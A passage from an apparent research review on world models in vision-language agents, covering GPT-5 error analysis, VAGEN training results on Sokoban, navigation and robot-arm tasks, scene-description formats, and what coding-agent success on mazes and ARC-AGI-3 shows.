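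Wang and colleagues found that missing changes and invented changes each made up exactly 41.8% of GPT-5's errors in the inverse task. The shares are equal because the model was only rearranging a fixed set of actions, so every change missing from one step has to turn up at another. The result therefore doesn't show that the model invents events.

InternVL3.5-241B, a large open model, did about as well on 960 questions made from real videos as it did on the simulated ones, so the simulator probably didn't cause the low scores.

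### Training an agent to describe and predict

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to plan. They compared five versions, which differed in what the model had to write before each action: nothing, free reasoning, a description of the current scene, a prediction of the next scene, or both a description and a prediction. The versions with descriptions or predictions also included some reasoning about the action.

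The overall score averages five tasks. Four are scored by success rate: Sokoban, moving through a grid while avoiding holes, navigating a simulated home, and controlling a robot arm. The fifth is scored by how closely the model can redraw an image in code.

| | Overall | Grid with holes | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free reasoning | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
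| Description | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Prediction | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Description and prediction | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Both, with extra training signals | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The version with both a description and a prediction scored 9 points higher than free reasoning, which is the fairest baseline because it also lets the model write before it acts. More than half of this gain came from the robot arm tasks, and most of that from a single task involving a drawer, where success rose from 0 to 0.88. The scores on the robot tasks are all multiples of one eighth, which is consistent with only eight trials per task. The version with only a description failed every robot task, although free reasoning did well on most of them, so some training runs may have gone wrong.

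The best version also received a reward when its descriptions and predictions matched the simulator's true state. It beat GPT-5, which scored 0.75 but had no training on these tasks.

These results suggest that practice at predicting the next scene can help an agent act, but they don't show that the agent plans by comparing predicted outcomes. In the required format, the model reasons about its action first and then predicts the result, so it normally predicts the outcome of only the action it has already picked. Researchers could test whether the prediction affects the model's final action by replacing it with a false one before the model gives that action.

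The best way to describe a scene in text depended on the task. In the grid with holes, ordinary sentences led to 71% success, coordinates to 63% and a grid of symbols to 49%. For the robot arm, coordinates led to slightly more success (94%) than sentences (91%). Wang and colleagues point out that the prompt for the robot arm already listed the objects' positions. The arm tasks therefore don't test whether the model can extract a 3D layout from a picture.

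### What success shows when a model can search or run code

When a model solves a maze by writing code, the program does the searching. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examines the related question of whether coding agents need a world model written as a program to solve ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions.

Such a program can still be evidence of a world model. If the prompt doesn't explain the switch and the model writes code that correctly predicts when the gate will open, the model has inferred how an action changes the world. A written search through a maze that the model has read from a picture is also evidence, because the model supplies both the layout and the results of the moves. A search through a ready-made list of connections is much weaker evidence, because the prompt already contains everything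 a world model would have to provide.

This also limits what we can conclude about VLMs from Richens and colleagues' proof that a broadly competent agent must contain a world model. If the agent is a VLM together with a prompt or program, the world model may be in the prompt or program rather than in the VLM's hidden states.

This shortcut is harder to use in household tasks because no list gives the result of every action. A program can find the shortest way to a fridge, but planning what to do there requires predicting whether the bottles in the door will fall when the robot pulls it open. Planning well in unfamiliar kitchens would be much stronger evidence of a spatial world model than solving mazes, provided the robot had no simulator and couldn't keep trying actions until one worked.
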